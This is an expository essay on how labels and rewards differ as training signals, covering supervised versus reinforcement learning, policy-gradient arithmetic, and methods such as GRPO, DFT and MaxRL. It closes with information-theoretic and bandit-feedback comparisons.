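# Reward design when the correct answer is known and when it is not

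## Correct answers and scores as training signals

Machine learning is the practice of building programs whose behaviour comes from data, not from rules written by a programmer. *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning* (Barto and Dietterich, 2004) describes two situations that call for it. In the first, people do a task easily but cannot say how they do it. For example, anyone who reads handwriting can label examples of letters with the correct reading, but almost nobody could write down the procedure. Training on correct answers like these is called *supervised learning*. In the second, hardly anyone can do the task well, but people can still score an attempt at it. The paper's examples are master-level chess and running a national power grid. Training on scores is called *reinforcement learning*.

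Both kinds of training share most of their vocabulary. The *input* is what the learner receives, such as an image, a chess position or a question in text. The *output* is what it produces, such as a letter, a move or an answer. Researchers usually call an output an *action* when it changes the learner's surroundings. The *policy* is the learner's rule for choosing outputs. It usually assigns a probability to each possible output, so the same input can lead to different outputs. The *target* is the correct output for a given input or, in a task like parking a car, the state the learner is meant to reach. A target shown to the learner is a *label*.

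Supervised learning needs a *loss*, a number that measures how far an output is from its label. Barto and Dietterich give the two standard choices. When an output can only be right or wrong, the loss is 0 if it matches the label and 1 otherwise. When the output is a quantity, the loss is usually the squared difference, so an output of 47 for a label of 50 has a loss of 9. Training searches for the policy with the lowest average loss over the examples, in the hope that it will also do well on new inputs from the same source.

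Reinforcement learning replaces the loss with a *reward*, a number that scores what the learner did without saying what it should have done. An *episode* is one complete attempt, for instance a game of chess or a trip through a maze, and it may contain many rewards. Their total is the *return*:

G = R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T

where T is the last step of the episode. The learner's objective is a high return on average, which is not the same thing as a high reward at the next step.

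An exercise in the standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (second edition, 2018), describes a robot that receives a reward of 1 for escaping from a maze and 0 at all other times. After a while, the designer finds that the robot is getting no better at escaping. The return, which is the sum of the rewards, is 1 whether the escape takes twenty steps or twenty thousand, so it doesn't favour the quicker route. A reward of −1 for every step before the exit fixes this, because the return then equals minus the number of steps spent inside. The designer can also fix it by discounting, which means picking a number γ below 1 and multiplying each reward by γ once for each step after the first. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives at the tenth step adds 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, to the return.

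### Instructive and evaluative feedback

For Barto and Sutton, the most important difference between reinforcement learning and other kinds of learning is that reinforcement learning uses *evaluative feedback*, which only rates the learner's output, rather than *instructive feedback*, which states the correct output. They add that purely evaluative feedback depends entirely on what the learner did, while purely instructive feedback is the same whatever it did.

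Suppose a program reads a smudged G as a C. The label is G regardless of the program's answer. A score of 0 for C rules out only C, so any other letter could still be correct. With a finer scale, a learner whose action earns 0.8 knows how good that action was, but not whether 0.8 is the best score available or close to the worst.

In *Supervised learning of outputs in the brain* (2020), Steven Byrnes describes the signal in supervised learning as "you messed up—you should have moved your leg" and the signal in reinforcement learning as only "you messed up". He calls the extra content "shoulda information" and considers it obvious that a learner who has it will learn much faster.

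Byrnes's version raises a question that applies to labels in general. If the correct action is available as a signal, why train anything instead of wiring the signal straight to the muscle? His main answer is that the signal arrives too late. Once a ball has hit someone in the face, it is easy to work out that they should have flinched, but by then flinching is of little use. They needed to flinch half a second earlier, in response to a shout of "watch out" or some other sign that the genome could not have anticipated. The late signal trains a predictor, which acts in time. (Byrnes has since added further reasons, but this is the one he develops.) Labels in machine learning are in a similar position. A person has already read the training image, so the label isn't needed to read that image, but it helps train a model to read images that nobody has read yet.

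A learner trained on evaluative feedback has to try actions to find out how good they are, whereas a learner trained on labels does not. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, in *Reinforcement Learning* (1996), give the example of a learner in situation 65, where it can take four actions. It takes action 2, receives 7 units of reward and moves to a new situation. Its next action loses it 4 units and returns it to situation 65, where it takes action 2 again and receives 5. It has now seen two different rewards for action 2 and has no information about the other three actions, one of which might yield 50.

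Trying the other three actions is *exploration*, and repeating the action with the best record so far is *exploitation*. No single choice can do both. A learner that only exploits may keep repeating a mediocre action forever, while one that only explores never uses what it has learned. Pure supervised learning doesn't have this dilemma, because the learner receives the label whatever it did.

### Who holds the target

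The training signal a task calls for depends on who knows the correct answer, and there are three possible arrangements. People often sort tasks into those with a known answer and those without one, which doesn't specify who knows it.

Feedback is instructive when it shows the learner the correct answer, as when a teacher writes the correct spelling above a misspelt word. The classic case in machine learning is character recognition, as Barto and Dietterich describe it. Each input is a small grid of pixels, paired with the one character it depicts out of 95 printable characters.

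**The designer knows the correct answer, but the learner receives only a score.** A bank has a customer's PIN on record, and the cash machine accepts or refuses the PIN someone types. Similarly, when a language model works through a mathematics problem, a program compares its final number with a stored answer the model never sees and returns 1 or 0. Training on such checks is called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*.

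For some tasks, nobody has the correct answer. Barto and Dietterich describe a mobile phone user in an area of poor coverage who walks around watching the signal indicator. No one knows where the best spot is. Each reading rates the user's current location but doesn't show which way to go next. A chatbot that writes a letter of condolence is in much the same position. People can say which of two letters they prefer, but there is no correct letter to compare them with.

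Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists "verifier-based objectives" and "preference rewards" as separate additions to the classical vocabulary. This roughly matches the distinction between the mathematics problem and the letter.

The mathematics problem and the letter may look identical to the learner, which receives a number in both cases, but they are very different for the designer. For example, a designer with a target can measure how far the learner fell short. Barto and Dietterich consider doing the same for the phone user by defining a loss as R(x*) − R(x), the signal strength at the best location x* minus the strength at the location x where the user stood. They point out that this formula is nearly useless, because nobody can compute it without knowing x*, and anyone who knows x* can go there.

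Stored answers and judges' scores also differ in whether they show the learner when to stop searching. Someone looking for "Adam Smith" in a telephone directory recognises the name on reaching it. A phone user looking for the best reception in the neighbourhood cannot identify it from a single reading and has to visit worse places to compare. Barto and Dietterich use this contrast to separate supervised from reinforcement learning, but it seems to apply within reinforcement learning as well. A mathematics problem with a stored answer is somewhat like the directory search, because a learner that scores 1 has found a correct answer and can stop. A learner whose letter scores 8 out of 10 still doesn't know whether a better letter is possible or whether the judge was right.

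In both the spelling lesson and the cash machine example, somebody has the answer, so withholding it seems unreasonable. Barto and Dietterich write that a designer can turn any supervised task into a reinforcement learning task by giving large rewards for small losses, but that it is unclear why anyone would want to, since the result is a harder problem. A reinforcement learning task generally can't be turned into a supervised one, because a reward does not contain the correct output.

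Even when the correct answer is known, it can be better to train a learner with a score than with the answer itself, because the answer often covers only part of what the learner must produce. In a mathematics problem, for example, the stored answer might be 42, while a correct response is a page of reasoning that ends in 42. Quite possibly nobody has written that page, and if somebody has, it is one of many derivations that would do. A label can therefore cover only the last line. With a score, the learner writes its own reasoning, and the check on the last line determines the score for the whole attempt. This score is a crude measure, since bad reasoning sometimes ends in the right number.

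So one task can belong to two of the three arrangements at once, when the designer has the final answer but nobody has the derivation. Such mixtures are common. The designer of a robot arm may know exactly where the object in its gripper should end up, while no one knows the sequence of motor voltages that would move it there smoothly. Any chess player can recognise checkmate, but in most positions no human can say for certain which move is best. It usually helps to ask which part of the output has a target, and who has it, before asking whether the answer is "known".

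### Sequences of actions

A system reading a character produces one output and receives one piece of feedback. Chess adds two further difficulties because a game takes dozens of moves.

The first difficulty is *delayed reward*. In the usual set-up for chess, the reward is 0 after every move until the game ends, and then 1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. A player who loses on move forty may have made the decisive mistake on move twelve, but the −1 alone does not identify that move. *Reinforcement Learning*, a set of course notes from Willamette University, describes the extreme case as a single bit of information, right or wrong, after a long sequence of inputs. The problem of dividing the credit or blame among the moves is called *temporal credit assignment*.

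Delay also means that the action with the best immediate reward can be the wrong one. Barto and Sutton describe an office robot that collects empty cans, with a reward of 1 for each can and −3 whenever its battery dies and someone has to rescue it. When the battery is low, recharging earns nothing, while searching may earn a can or two at once. Whether recharging is worthwhile depends on how many cans the robot can then collect with a full battery, which the next reward does not reflect.

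The second difficulty is that the learner's data depend on its own choices. In character recognition, somebody collects the images beforehand, and misreading a G has no effect on which image comes next. In a sequence of decisions, each output helps determine the next input. A maze robot that always turns left at the first fork learns nothing about what is on the right. *Contrast with Supervised Learning*, a lecture slide from Tel Aviv University, notes that a small local change in the policy can therefore make a huge change in the return. If the robot turns right once, it may end up in a different half of the maze, with different rewards and different things to learn.

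Labels help with delayed feedback, but not with the fact that the learner's own choices affect which situations it faces. A chess teacher who named the correct move in every position would remove the delay, although Barto and Dietterich object that this is slow, tedious work and that the teacher may not know enough to do it. Even a perfect teacher would not solve the second problem. Records of a good driver don't show what to do with two wheels off the road, because a good driver doesn't put them there, but the learner eventually might.

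### Kinds of reward

Four terms describe most of the rewards discussed here. A *binary reward* has two values, one for success and one for failure. A *graded reward* also has intermediate values for partial success. A *distance-based reward* is a graded reward computed from how far an output or state is from a known target. A *sparse reward* is zero for nearly everything the learner tries.

These categories overlap. The cash machine's response is binary, and it is also sparse for a thief who guesses at random among ten thousand four-digit PINs. A binary reward for calling a coin toss is not sparse. Sparseness depends on the learner as well as the scoring rule. A reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise is sparse for a model that solves one problem in a thousand, but not for one that solves half of them. Barto and Sutton similarly write that sparse reward is partly a problem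 with the policy, which keeps the learner away from rewarded states.

A designer needs a known target to use a distance-based reward. The phone user's signal bars give a graded reward as the user walks, but they don't measure distance to anything. The signal may be strong at a spot across the neighbourhood from the best one.

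## How a label and a reward change the learner

Training changes a learner's *parameters*, the numbers that determine its policy, in many small steps. Each step follows a *gradient*, a list of how fast an objective would rise with a slight increase in each parameter, and changes every parameter in proportion to its entry in the list. Labels and rewards both work through gradients, so we can compare them by calculating one update of each kind.

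The calculation is easiest for a policy that picks one output from a fixed set. A language model does this every time it writes a *token*, which is a word or part of a word. The model first computes a score zᵢ for each possible output i, known as its *logit*. The *softmax* function then converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Raising one logit makes that output more likely and all the others less likely, since the probabilities must add up to 1.

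### The push from a label

Designers use *cross-entropy* as the loss, which is −log p, where p is the policy's probability for the label. It is 0 when p is 1, about 0.7 when p is 0.5, and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. A loss of 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch would not help, because raising a logit slightly usually leaves the most likely output, and therefore the loss, unchanged.

Lowering the loss means raising log p. For a label y, the softmax formula gives

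log p = z_y − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Increasing z_y raises the first term at a rate of 1. It also raises the second term, at a rate of exp(z_y) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which is just p. The net rate is 1 − p. Every other logit zᵢ appears only in the second term, so its rate is −pᵢ. One update therefore pushes the label's logit up by 1 − p and pushes each other logit down by that output's own probability. (The designer multiplies all of these by a small step size.)

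A label has the most effect when the policy is most wrong. The push on the correct output's logit is 0.99 when that output has a probability of 0.01, and falls to 0.01 when the probability is 0.99.

### The push from a reward

With rewards, the objective is the expected reward, which is the sum of pᵢrᵢ over all outputs. Under a binary reward with a single correct output, this sum is simply p, the probability of being correct. The objective has changed from log p to p, and calculus relates their gradients:

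∇p = p · ∇log p

When the model learns from a reward, the gradient on the correct output's logit is p(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives that output. A label gives a gradient of 1 − p, which is 1/p times as large. The label's gradient is therefore 100 times as large at p = 0.01 (0.99 compared with 0.0099) and twice as large at p = 0.5.

If a policy has one hundred equally likely outputs and the step size is 1, one update from a label raises the correct output's probability from 1% to about 2.7%. One average update from a binary reward raises it from 1% to about 1.01%.

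The learner can't compute p, the probability of the correct output, without knowing which output is correct, so it has to estimate the gradient from its own attempts. If output i has probability pᵢ and reward rᵢ, the gradient of the expected reward is Σ rᵢ∇pᵢ. Since ∇pᵢ = pᵢ∇log pᵢ, this equals Σ pᵢrᵢ∇log pᵢ, the average of r∇log p over outputs drawn from the policy. The learner can therefore estimate it by drawing an output, computing the gradient that would make that output more likely, and multiplying by the reward. Ronald Williams published this method in 1992 under the name REINFORCE, and gradients of this kind are called *policy gradients*.

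Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, point out that such an update looks like supervised learning, except that the learner produced the label itself. In the running example, 99 attempts in 100 earn a reward of 0 and change nothing. The remaining attempt earns 1 and pushes the correct logit up by 0.99, exactly as a label would. The average push over the 100 attempts is 0.0099.

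The missing label only partly explains the factor of 100. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) derives the push on the correct logit for any loss f(p) that depends on the label's probability p. The push is −f′(p) · p(1 − p), where f′ is the slope of the loss. For −log p this gives 1 − p, and for the loss 1 − p it gives p(1 − p), the same as for a binary reward. The factor of 1/p therefore comes from the logarithm, and a designer who has labels can choose either push. Without the label, the learner must search for the correct output and produce it before anything can reinforce it.

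### Comparing attempts in a group

A reward of 1 means little unless we know how well the model usually does on the problem. Training methods therefore subtract a *baseline*, an estimate of the usual reward, from each reward and reinforce only responses that score above it. Proximal Policy Optimization, an older method, estimates the baseline with a second network about as large as the model.

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, removed the second network. In their method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model writes a group of G attempts at the same problem, and each attempt's reward r becomes an *advantage*:

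A = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The advantage replaces the reward in the policy gradient and scales the update for every token of the attempt, including any bad steps in an attempt that succeeded. If one attempt in eight is correct, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the correct attempt has an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong one has −0.38. If four are correct, the advantages are 1 and −1. Shao and colleagues used groups of 64 attempts and raised their model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%.

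The formula fails when every attempt earns the same reward, because each reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is 0, which makes the advantage 0/0. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains that standard implementations set the advantage to 0 in this case, so the attempts contribute nothing to the update.

Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, gives the probability of this for a problem the model solves with probability p:

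p^G + (1 − p)^G

At p = 0.01, nearly all of the waste comes from groups in which every attempt fails, which are about 92% of groups of 8 and 53% of groups of 64. Easy problems also cause waste, because at p = 0.99 about 92% of groups of 8 are entirely correct. Koyluoglu tested an untrained model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 37,970 mathematics problems with eight attempts each. On 51.4% of the problems, the attempts were either all wrong or all right. The waste on easy problems also grows with training. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system for language models, reports that the number of fully solved problems kept rising as the model improved.

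Their remedy, *dynamic sampling*, is to generate more groups than the update needs, discard those with equal rewards and continue until the batch is full. Every remaining group then affects the update, but generating the discarded attempts still takes compute. To reach the same accuracy in Koyluoglu's experiments, DAPO generated 2.1 times as many attempts as a method that predicts, before generating any, which problems will give mixed results. This method sorts problems by how often the untrained model solved them and keeps updating its estimate of which difficulty levels produce mixed groups. With the best settings for each, it reached 42.9% accuracy, compared with 41.6% for picking problems at random and 37.5% before training.

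Dynamic sampling doesn't help with the hardest problems either. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects that when every problem gets the same group size, hard problems are usually discarded, which tilts training toward medium difficulty. It proposes varying the number of attempts from problem to problem instead.

*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) raises a different objection, that dynamic sampling amplifies the average wrong attempt much more than the average correct one. For example, with p = 0.01 and groups of 8, a correct attempt almost always has a wrong one in its group, so dynamic sampling rarely discards it. A wrong attempt shares its group with a correct one only about 7% of the time, so keeping only those groups makes its average advantage about 15 times larger. However, the advantages in each remaining group still add up to zero. The total penalty on wrong attempts therefore grows only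 as the number of correct attempts in the batch grows, and it is not clear that the asymmetry changes the overall balance of the update.

Another option is a graded reward, which can separate attempts that a binary reward scores equally. Yuan, Nian and colleagues (2026) report in *SEVA* that a graded reward restarted stalled training. But if p is exactly 0, no choice of problems or group size will help a learner with a binary reward. Davis and Recht make the same point about the whole family of methods, saying that training can't make progress if neither the model nor the engineer can produce a correct answer.

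### Writing a label as a reward

The identity behind REINFORCE also works in reverse. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, use it to rewrite *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), the further training of a model to reproduce example answers. Imagine that the model draws its own answers instead. It receives a reward only for reproducing the example y\* exactly, and the size of that reward is 1 divided by the answer's probability. If π(y) is the model's probability for an answer y, the average update is

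Σ_y π(y) · (1[y = y\*] / π(y)) · ∇log π(y) = ∇log π(y\*)

The term 1[y = y\*] equals 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, so only the y\* term remains in the sum. The two factors of π(y) cancel, which leaves the ordinary cross-entropy gradient. SFT is therefore the same, on average, as a policy gradient with an exact-match reward weighted by 1/p. In the running example, the model would succeed once in a hundred attempts and receive a reward of 100 for that success.

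Wu and colleagues blame this weight for SFT's tendency to generalise worse than reinforcement learning. They argue that when the example answer is very unlikely, the weight becomes enormous, which makes training unstable and encourages memorisation. The claim about instability seems overstated, because SFT trains directly on the example answer instead of drawing answers and waiting for a rare, huge reward, and its push on a logit can never exceed 1. The concern about memorisation is more plausible, since the tokens to which the model gives the lowest probability get the largest pushes, and some of those tokens may only reflect how one person happened to phrase a solution.

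Their fix, *Dynamic Fine-Tuning* (DFT), multiplies the loss on each token by the model's current probability p for that token and treats the multiplier as a constant when computing the gradient. This cancels the 1/p factor and reduces the push on the token's logit from 1 − p to p(1 − p). A token with a probability of 0.01 then has a hundredth of its former influence, and one with a probability of 0.9 has nine tenths.

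DFT applies the multiplier to single tokens because the probability of a whole answer is too small to be useful. An answer of 1,000 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁶. The method therefore corresponds to a reward for predicting each next token correctly when all the earlier tokens are correct, which is much easier than writing the whole answer unaided.

Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 worked mathematics solutions and tested them on five benchmarks. The average score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 15.9% to 18.0% with SFT and to 31.6% with DFT. On the olympiad problems, SFT lowered its score from 15.9% to 12.6%, while DFT raised it to 27.1%. The weaker LLaMA-3.2-3B gained less, rising from 1.2% to 3.2% with SFT and to 4.7% with DFT.

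Li and colleagues found that the benefit depends on what the model already knows. They compared the usual loss with 1 − p, which is essentially equivalent to DFT, in three subjects:

| Subject | Model | Average probability of the example tokens before training | Score with −log p | Score with 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.81 | 22.7% | 36.5% |
| Medicine | LLaMA-3.1-8B | about 0.50 | 47.2% | 45.9% |
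| Puzzles with letters drawn in text characters | Qwen2.5-7B | about 0.01 | 35.2% | 0% |

The probabilities for medicine and the puzzles are typical values for each subject. The puzzles are a real case of the running example. Their correct tokens have a probability of about 0.01, so removing the factor of 1/p removes nearly all of the push toward them, and the model never solves a puzzle. In mathematics, however, the unlikely tokens seem to be mostly noise. When Li and colleagues kept the usual loss but ignored every token with a probability below 0.2, the same mathematics model scored 38.2%, slightly better than with the 1 − p loss.

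A later criticism of DFT is that it *drifts*. Its weights come from the model being trained, so a token that starts out likely gets a large weight, becomes more likely and then gets an even larger weight. In *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025) describe this as a feedback loop in which the model concentrates on less and less of its training data. When they trained LLaMA-2-7B on 10,000 medical questions, SFT raised its average score from 31.4% to 33.4%, while DFT lowered it to 29.2%. With 100,000 questions, DFT scored 38.1% and SFT 35.7%, so drift did not always outweigh DFT's benefits.

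Zhu and colleagues add a penalty for moving away from the original model's probabilities. With this penalty, the DFT-trained model scored 42.0% after 10,000 questions. Adding the same penalty to plain SFT gave only 31.0%, so the gain appears to depend on both DFT's reweighting and the penalty.

*PriFT* (Wang, Salzmann and colleagues, 2026) measured the drift directly by tracking token probabilities in 64 answers kept out of training. DFT soon pushed the initially likely tokens close to certainty and the least likely ones toward zero. SFT showed the same pattern more weakly. To prevent the drift, *PriFT* computes the token weights from a frozen copy of the model made before fine-tuning. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this change alone raised the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts by 14.8 percentage points. The copy has to be made before any fine-tuning, because one already trained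 on 2,000 examples gave noticeably worse weights.

*GFT* (Gan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) applies DFT's multiplier only to tokens below a chosen probability and leaves the ordinary push on all other tokens unchanged.

### Giving a reward the weight of a label

DFT makes labels behave more like rewards. Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, go in the opposite direction and restore the factor of 1/p to reinforcement learning. Their method, MaxRL, starts from a standard series for the logarithm:

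log p = −Σ (1 − p)^k / k, for k = 1, 2, 3, …

The quantity (1 − p)^k is the probability that k attempts all fail. One minus this is *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Taking gradients of both sides gives

∇log p = ∇pass@1 + ½∇pass@2 + ⅓∇pass@3 + …

Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term, which is ∇p. Each further term adds weight on hard problems, where success is likely only over many attempts. Term k equals (1 − p)^(k−1) · ∇p, so stopping after T terms multiplies ∇p by

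w(p) = (1 − (1 − p)^T) / p

At p = 0.01, this weight is 1 with one term of the series, 7.7 with eight, 47 with 64, and 100 with the full series, which is the same weight the label gives.

MaxRL doesn't need to estimate these terms separately. Suppose the model makes N attempts and K of them succeed. REINFORCE sums the log-probability gradients of the successful attempts and divides by N. MaxRL divides the same sum by K, and skips the problem if K is 0. If one of eight attempts succeeds, it counts eight times as much as under REINFORCE.

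Dividing by K works because the average gradient over successful attempts is an unbiased estimate of ∇log p whenever there is at least one success. The probability of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^N, and multiplying it by ∇log p gives exactly the series cut off after N terms. In REINFORCE, more attempts therefore give a less noisy estimate of the same gradient, while in MaxRL they also bring the objective closer to log p.

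In practice, Tajwar and colleagues also subtract the group's mean reward, so each attempt's advantage is (r − mean) / mean. This differs from GRPO's formula only in dividing by the mean instead of the standard deviation. Because they still skip groups with no successes, the series loses one term. With a fixed number of attempts, the expected gradient on hard problems is much smaller than the gradient a label would give, as *SERA* (2026) points out. At p = 0.01 with 16 attempts, it is only 14% as large. SERA keeps the total number of attempts the same but gives more of them to the harder problems.

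Davis and Recht had already analysed the rule of averaging over successes in 2025, as a form of *rejection sampling* (generating answers and training only on the correct ones). They showed that several popular methods each raise an increasing function of the success rate p, and that the choice of advantage determines which function. For REINFORCE, the function is p itself. For rejection sampling, it is close to log p, or exactly log p if the model keeps trying until it has a set number of successes. For GRPO, it is close to 2 arcsin √p, whose slope is 1/√(p(1 − p)).

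The slope of the function is the weight on ∇p, so the methods can be compared by how much they emphasise problems of different difficulty:

| Method | Weight at p = 0.01 | Weight at p = 0.5 | Weight at p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO, very large groups | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| MaxRL, 8 terms | 7.7 | 2 | 1 |
| MaxRL, 64 terms | 47 | 2 | 1 |
| Label, or exact rejection sampling | 100 | 2 | 1 |

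GRPO is the only method here that gives extra weight to problems the model has nearly mastered. Its weight of 10 on hard problems requires very large groups. In groups of 8, Davis and Recht's formula gives a weight of about 2.6 at p = 0.01, because most groups contain no successes.

Tajwar and colleagues first tested MaxRL on image classification, where the available labels let them compare it with exact cross-entropy training. They hid the labels from the learner and gave it a reward of 1 for choosing the correct class. REINFORCE started with a low success rate and made almost no progress, while MaxRL came close to cross-entropy training once it had enough attempts per image.

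They then trained a small model on a million different mazes, where exact cross-entropy training is not available. MaxRL with 4 attempts per maze did better than RLOO, a version of REINFORCE with a baseline, with 128, and MaxRL with 16 did better than GRPO with 128. On a fixed set of school mathematics problems, RLOO and GRPO improved faster at first and peaked after about 10 passes through the data, but MaxRL overtook them at around 30 passes.

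The largest experiments used Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and about 50,000 mathematics problems. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on single attempts. The difference was larger over many attempts, where GRPO often made the model less likely to find a correct answer than before training. MaxRL improved on both the original and the GRPO-trained model in 7 of 8 such comparisons. With a perfect checker to pick out correct answers, it needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer attempts than GRPO. Tajwar and colleagues suspect that GRPO's extra weight on very easy problems contributes to its loss of variety, but they leave this for later work.

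MaxRL adds the factor of 1/p and DFT removes it, yet both report large gains in mathematics, possibly because p refers to different things. In DFT, a low p marks an unlikely token in somebody else's solution, which may be an arbitrary choice of words. In MaxRL, a low p marks a problem the model rarely solves, and the extra weight goes to a successful solution the model wrote itself. Extra weight on hard problems could therefore be useful even if extra weight on unlikely wording is not.

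*ANCORA* (2026) trains a model on problems that the model poses itself. It adopted MaxRL's weighting but found no large or consistent difference from GRPO's weighting in early runs, which the paper says were not a controlled comparison.

Davis and Recht also see no general reason to prefer log p, or any other increasing function, to p itself. All of these functions have the same best policy when there is only one question, or when there are many and the model is capable of answering every one correctly. If training ends before the model reaches that policy, the choice of function affects which questions it gets better at answering. They add that log p is a true likelihood only when a question has one correct answer. That condition fits a mathematics problem with a single final number better than a maze with several valid routes.

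Zheng (2026), in *RL2ML*, makes the weighting adjustable by setting the weight on ∇p to p^(−γ), so γ = 0 gives ordinary reinforcement learning and γ = 1 gives the weight of a label. At p = 0.01, γ = 0.5 gives a weight of 10 and γ = 1.5 gives 1,000. Zheng derives an unbiased estimator for a truncated version of each objective and shows that larger values of γ amplify updates that rest on one or two lucky successes, which also amplifies the noise. The best γ therefore depends on the problems, the number of attempts and the measure of success, and may well be below 1. Zheng supports this with theory and stylised examples, and also warns that changing γ changes the size of the updates. If two methods use the same step size, one may appear to have a better objective simply because its updates are larger.

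## How much each signal tells the learner

Suppose a dial has 100 settings, one of which is correct, and to the learner they all seem equally likely. We can measure feedback about the dial in *bits*. One bit halves the number of equally likely candidates, and an event with probability p carries −log₂ p bits, so rarer events carry more bits. A label names the correct setting, which had a probability of 1 in 100, so it carries log₂ 100, or about 6.64 bits.

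With a binary reward, the learner tries a setting and finds out only whether it was right. Success on the first guess would also give 6.64 bits, but it happens once in 100 times. The other 99 times, the learner rules out a single setting, which is worth 0.0145 bits. On average, the first guess gives

0.01 × 6.64 + 0.99 × 0.0145 ≈ 0.08 bits

A learner that never repeats a guess needs about 50 guesses on average to find the setting, while one that keeps no record of wrong guesses, such as the simplest policy-gradient learner, needs 100.

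Slightly richer feedback can greatly reduce the number of guesses. If the learner finds out whether the correct setting is higher or lower than its guess, it can start near the middle and discard about half of the remaining settings each time, so it needs at most 7 guesses. Learning the exact distance can reduce the number further. If the learner guesses setting 1 and finds out that it is off by 37, the correct setting must be 38. If it guesses setting 50 instead, the same distance leaves two possibilities, 13 and 87.

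| Feedback on the dial | Average information from the first attempt | Guesses needed to reach the correct setting |
|---|---|---|
| Label | 6.64 bits | 1, after seeing the label |
| Right or wrong | 0.08 bits | About 50 on average |
| Higher, lower or correct | 1.07 bits | At most 7 |
| Exact distance, starting at one end | 6.64 bits | At most 2 |
| Exact distance, starting at setting 50 | 5.66 bits | At most 3 |

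These bit counts are upper limits on what a learner can get from each signal, because they assume it knows how the reward is computed. Suppose it tries setting 1 and receives a reward of −37. If it knows that the reward is minus the distance, it can go straight to 38. If it doesn't, it has nothing to compare −37 to. It might then try setting 2, receive −36, and conclude that moving up helps, but it would approach the answer one step at a time. Policy-gradient methods are closer to this second learner, because they use the reward only to set how strongly to reinforce the output they tried.

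### Learning from "right" or "wrong"

Most learners face many different inputs and need a rule that covers all of them. *Efficient Bandit Algorithms for Online Multiclass Prediction* (Kakade, Shalev-Shwartz and Tewari, 2008) studies such a learner. In each round, the learner receives an input, picks one of k labels, and finds out only whether the pick was correct. The paper's main example is a website that shows a visitor an advert and observes whether they click, but not whether they would have clicked on a different one. Researchers call this *bandit feedback*, after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), where a gambler sees the payout only for the arm they pulled.

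Kakade and colleagues point out that an old method, the *halving algorithm*, still works here. The learner starts with a list H of candidate rules, at least one of which is always right. In each round it makes the prediction that the most rules agree on. If the prediction is wrong, it deletes every rule that made it. With k labels, the most popular prediction has the support of at least 1/k of the rules, so each mistake removes at least that share. The perfect rule always survives, so after M mistakes

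(1 − 1/k)^M · |H| ≥ 1

where |H| is the number of rules at the start. This gives M ≤ k ln|H|. For 26 letters and a million candidate rules, the learner makes at most 359 mistakes. If it saw the correct letter each time, it could delete every rule that disagreed with that letter. Each mistake would then remove at least half of the rules, so it would make at most 19.

The halving algorithm must track every rule, which is impossible for large classes of rules. Kakade and colleagues therefore built a practical method, the *Banditron*, from the classic Perceptron. The Perceptron keeps a list of weights for each label. After a mistake, it adds the input to the correct label's weights and subtracts it from the predicted label's weights. A learner with bandit feedback can't do the addition, because the feedback doesn't reveal which label was correct.

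The Banditron gets around this by occasionally picking a label at random. If the random pick is right, the learner knows the correct label and can do the addition, dividing it by the probability of having picked that label. With 26 letters and random picks in 10% of rounds, this makes the addition 260 times its normal size whenever the correct letter was not already the favourite. The division makes the average update exactly the same as the Perceptron's, but individual updates are much noisier. On data that a linear rule can classify with some room to spare, the Perceptron makes a limited number of mistakes however long it runs, while the guaranteed limit on the Banditron's mistakes grows with the square root of the number of rounds.

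In *The price of bandit information in multiclass online classification*, Daniely and Halbertal (2018) separated the effect of missing labels from that of the learning method by comparing the best possible learners with and without labels, ignoring computation time. They showed that when some candidate rule is always right, bandit feedback multiplies the number of mistakes by at most 8k log k, and for some classes of rules by at least (k − 1)/2.

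The lower figure comes from the dial example. If every possible rule is a candidate, the answer for one input gives no information about the others, so each input is a separate dial. The learner makes at most one mistake per input with labels, but (k − 1)/2 on average without them, or 49.5 for 100 settings. Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues later showed in *Bandit-Feedback Online Multiclass Classification* (2024) that the worst-case ratio of mistakes without labels to mistakes with them is proportional to k for learners that can make random choices. The extra factor of log k is unavoidable only for learners that can't.

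Often no candidate rule is perfect. Researchers then count *regret*, the number of mistakes beyond those of the best rule in the class. Daniely and Halbertal found that bandit feedback multiplies regret by about √k at most, and that this is the right order of magnitude in the worst case. However, Erez, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *The Real Price of Bandit Information in Multiclass Classification*, noticed that the worst case relied on inputs with many correct labels. When each input has just one, and the number of candidate rules is finite, they proved that the best achievable regret over T rounds is about

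min(|H| + √T, √(kT log|H|))

up to logarithmic factors. With labels, regret grows roughly as √T. For a fairly small class of rules, the learner with bandit feedback therefore pays a one-off cost of about |H| and then does almost as well as if it had labels.

For example, with 100 labels and a million rounds, regret with label feedback is about 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. With bandit feedback, it is about 1,500 for a class of 500 rules and about 10,000 for a class of a million rules, where it reaches the full √k = 10 times the regret with label feedback. Neural networks can represent far more than a million rules, so the improvement for small classes probably doesn't help them much.

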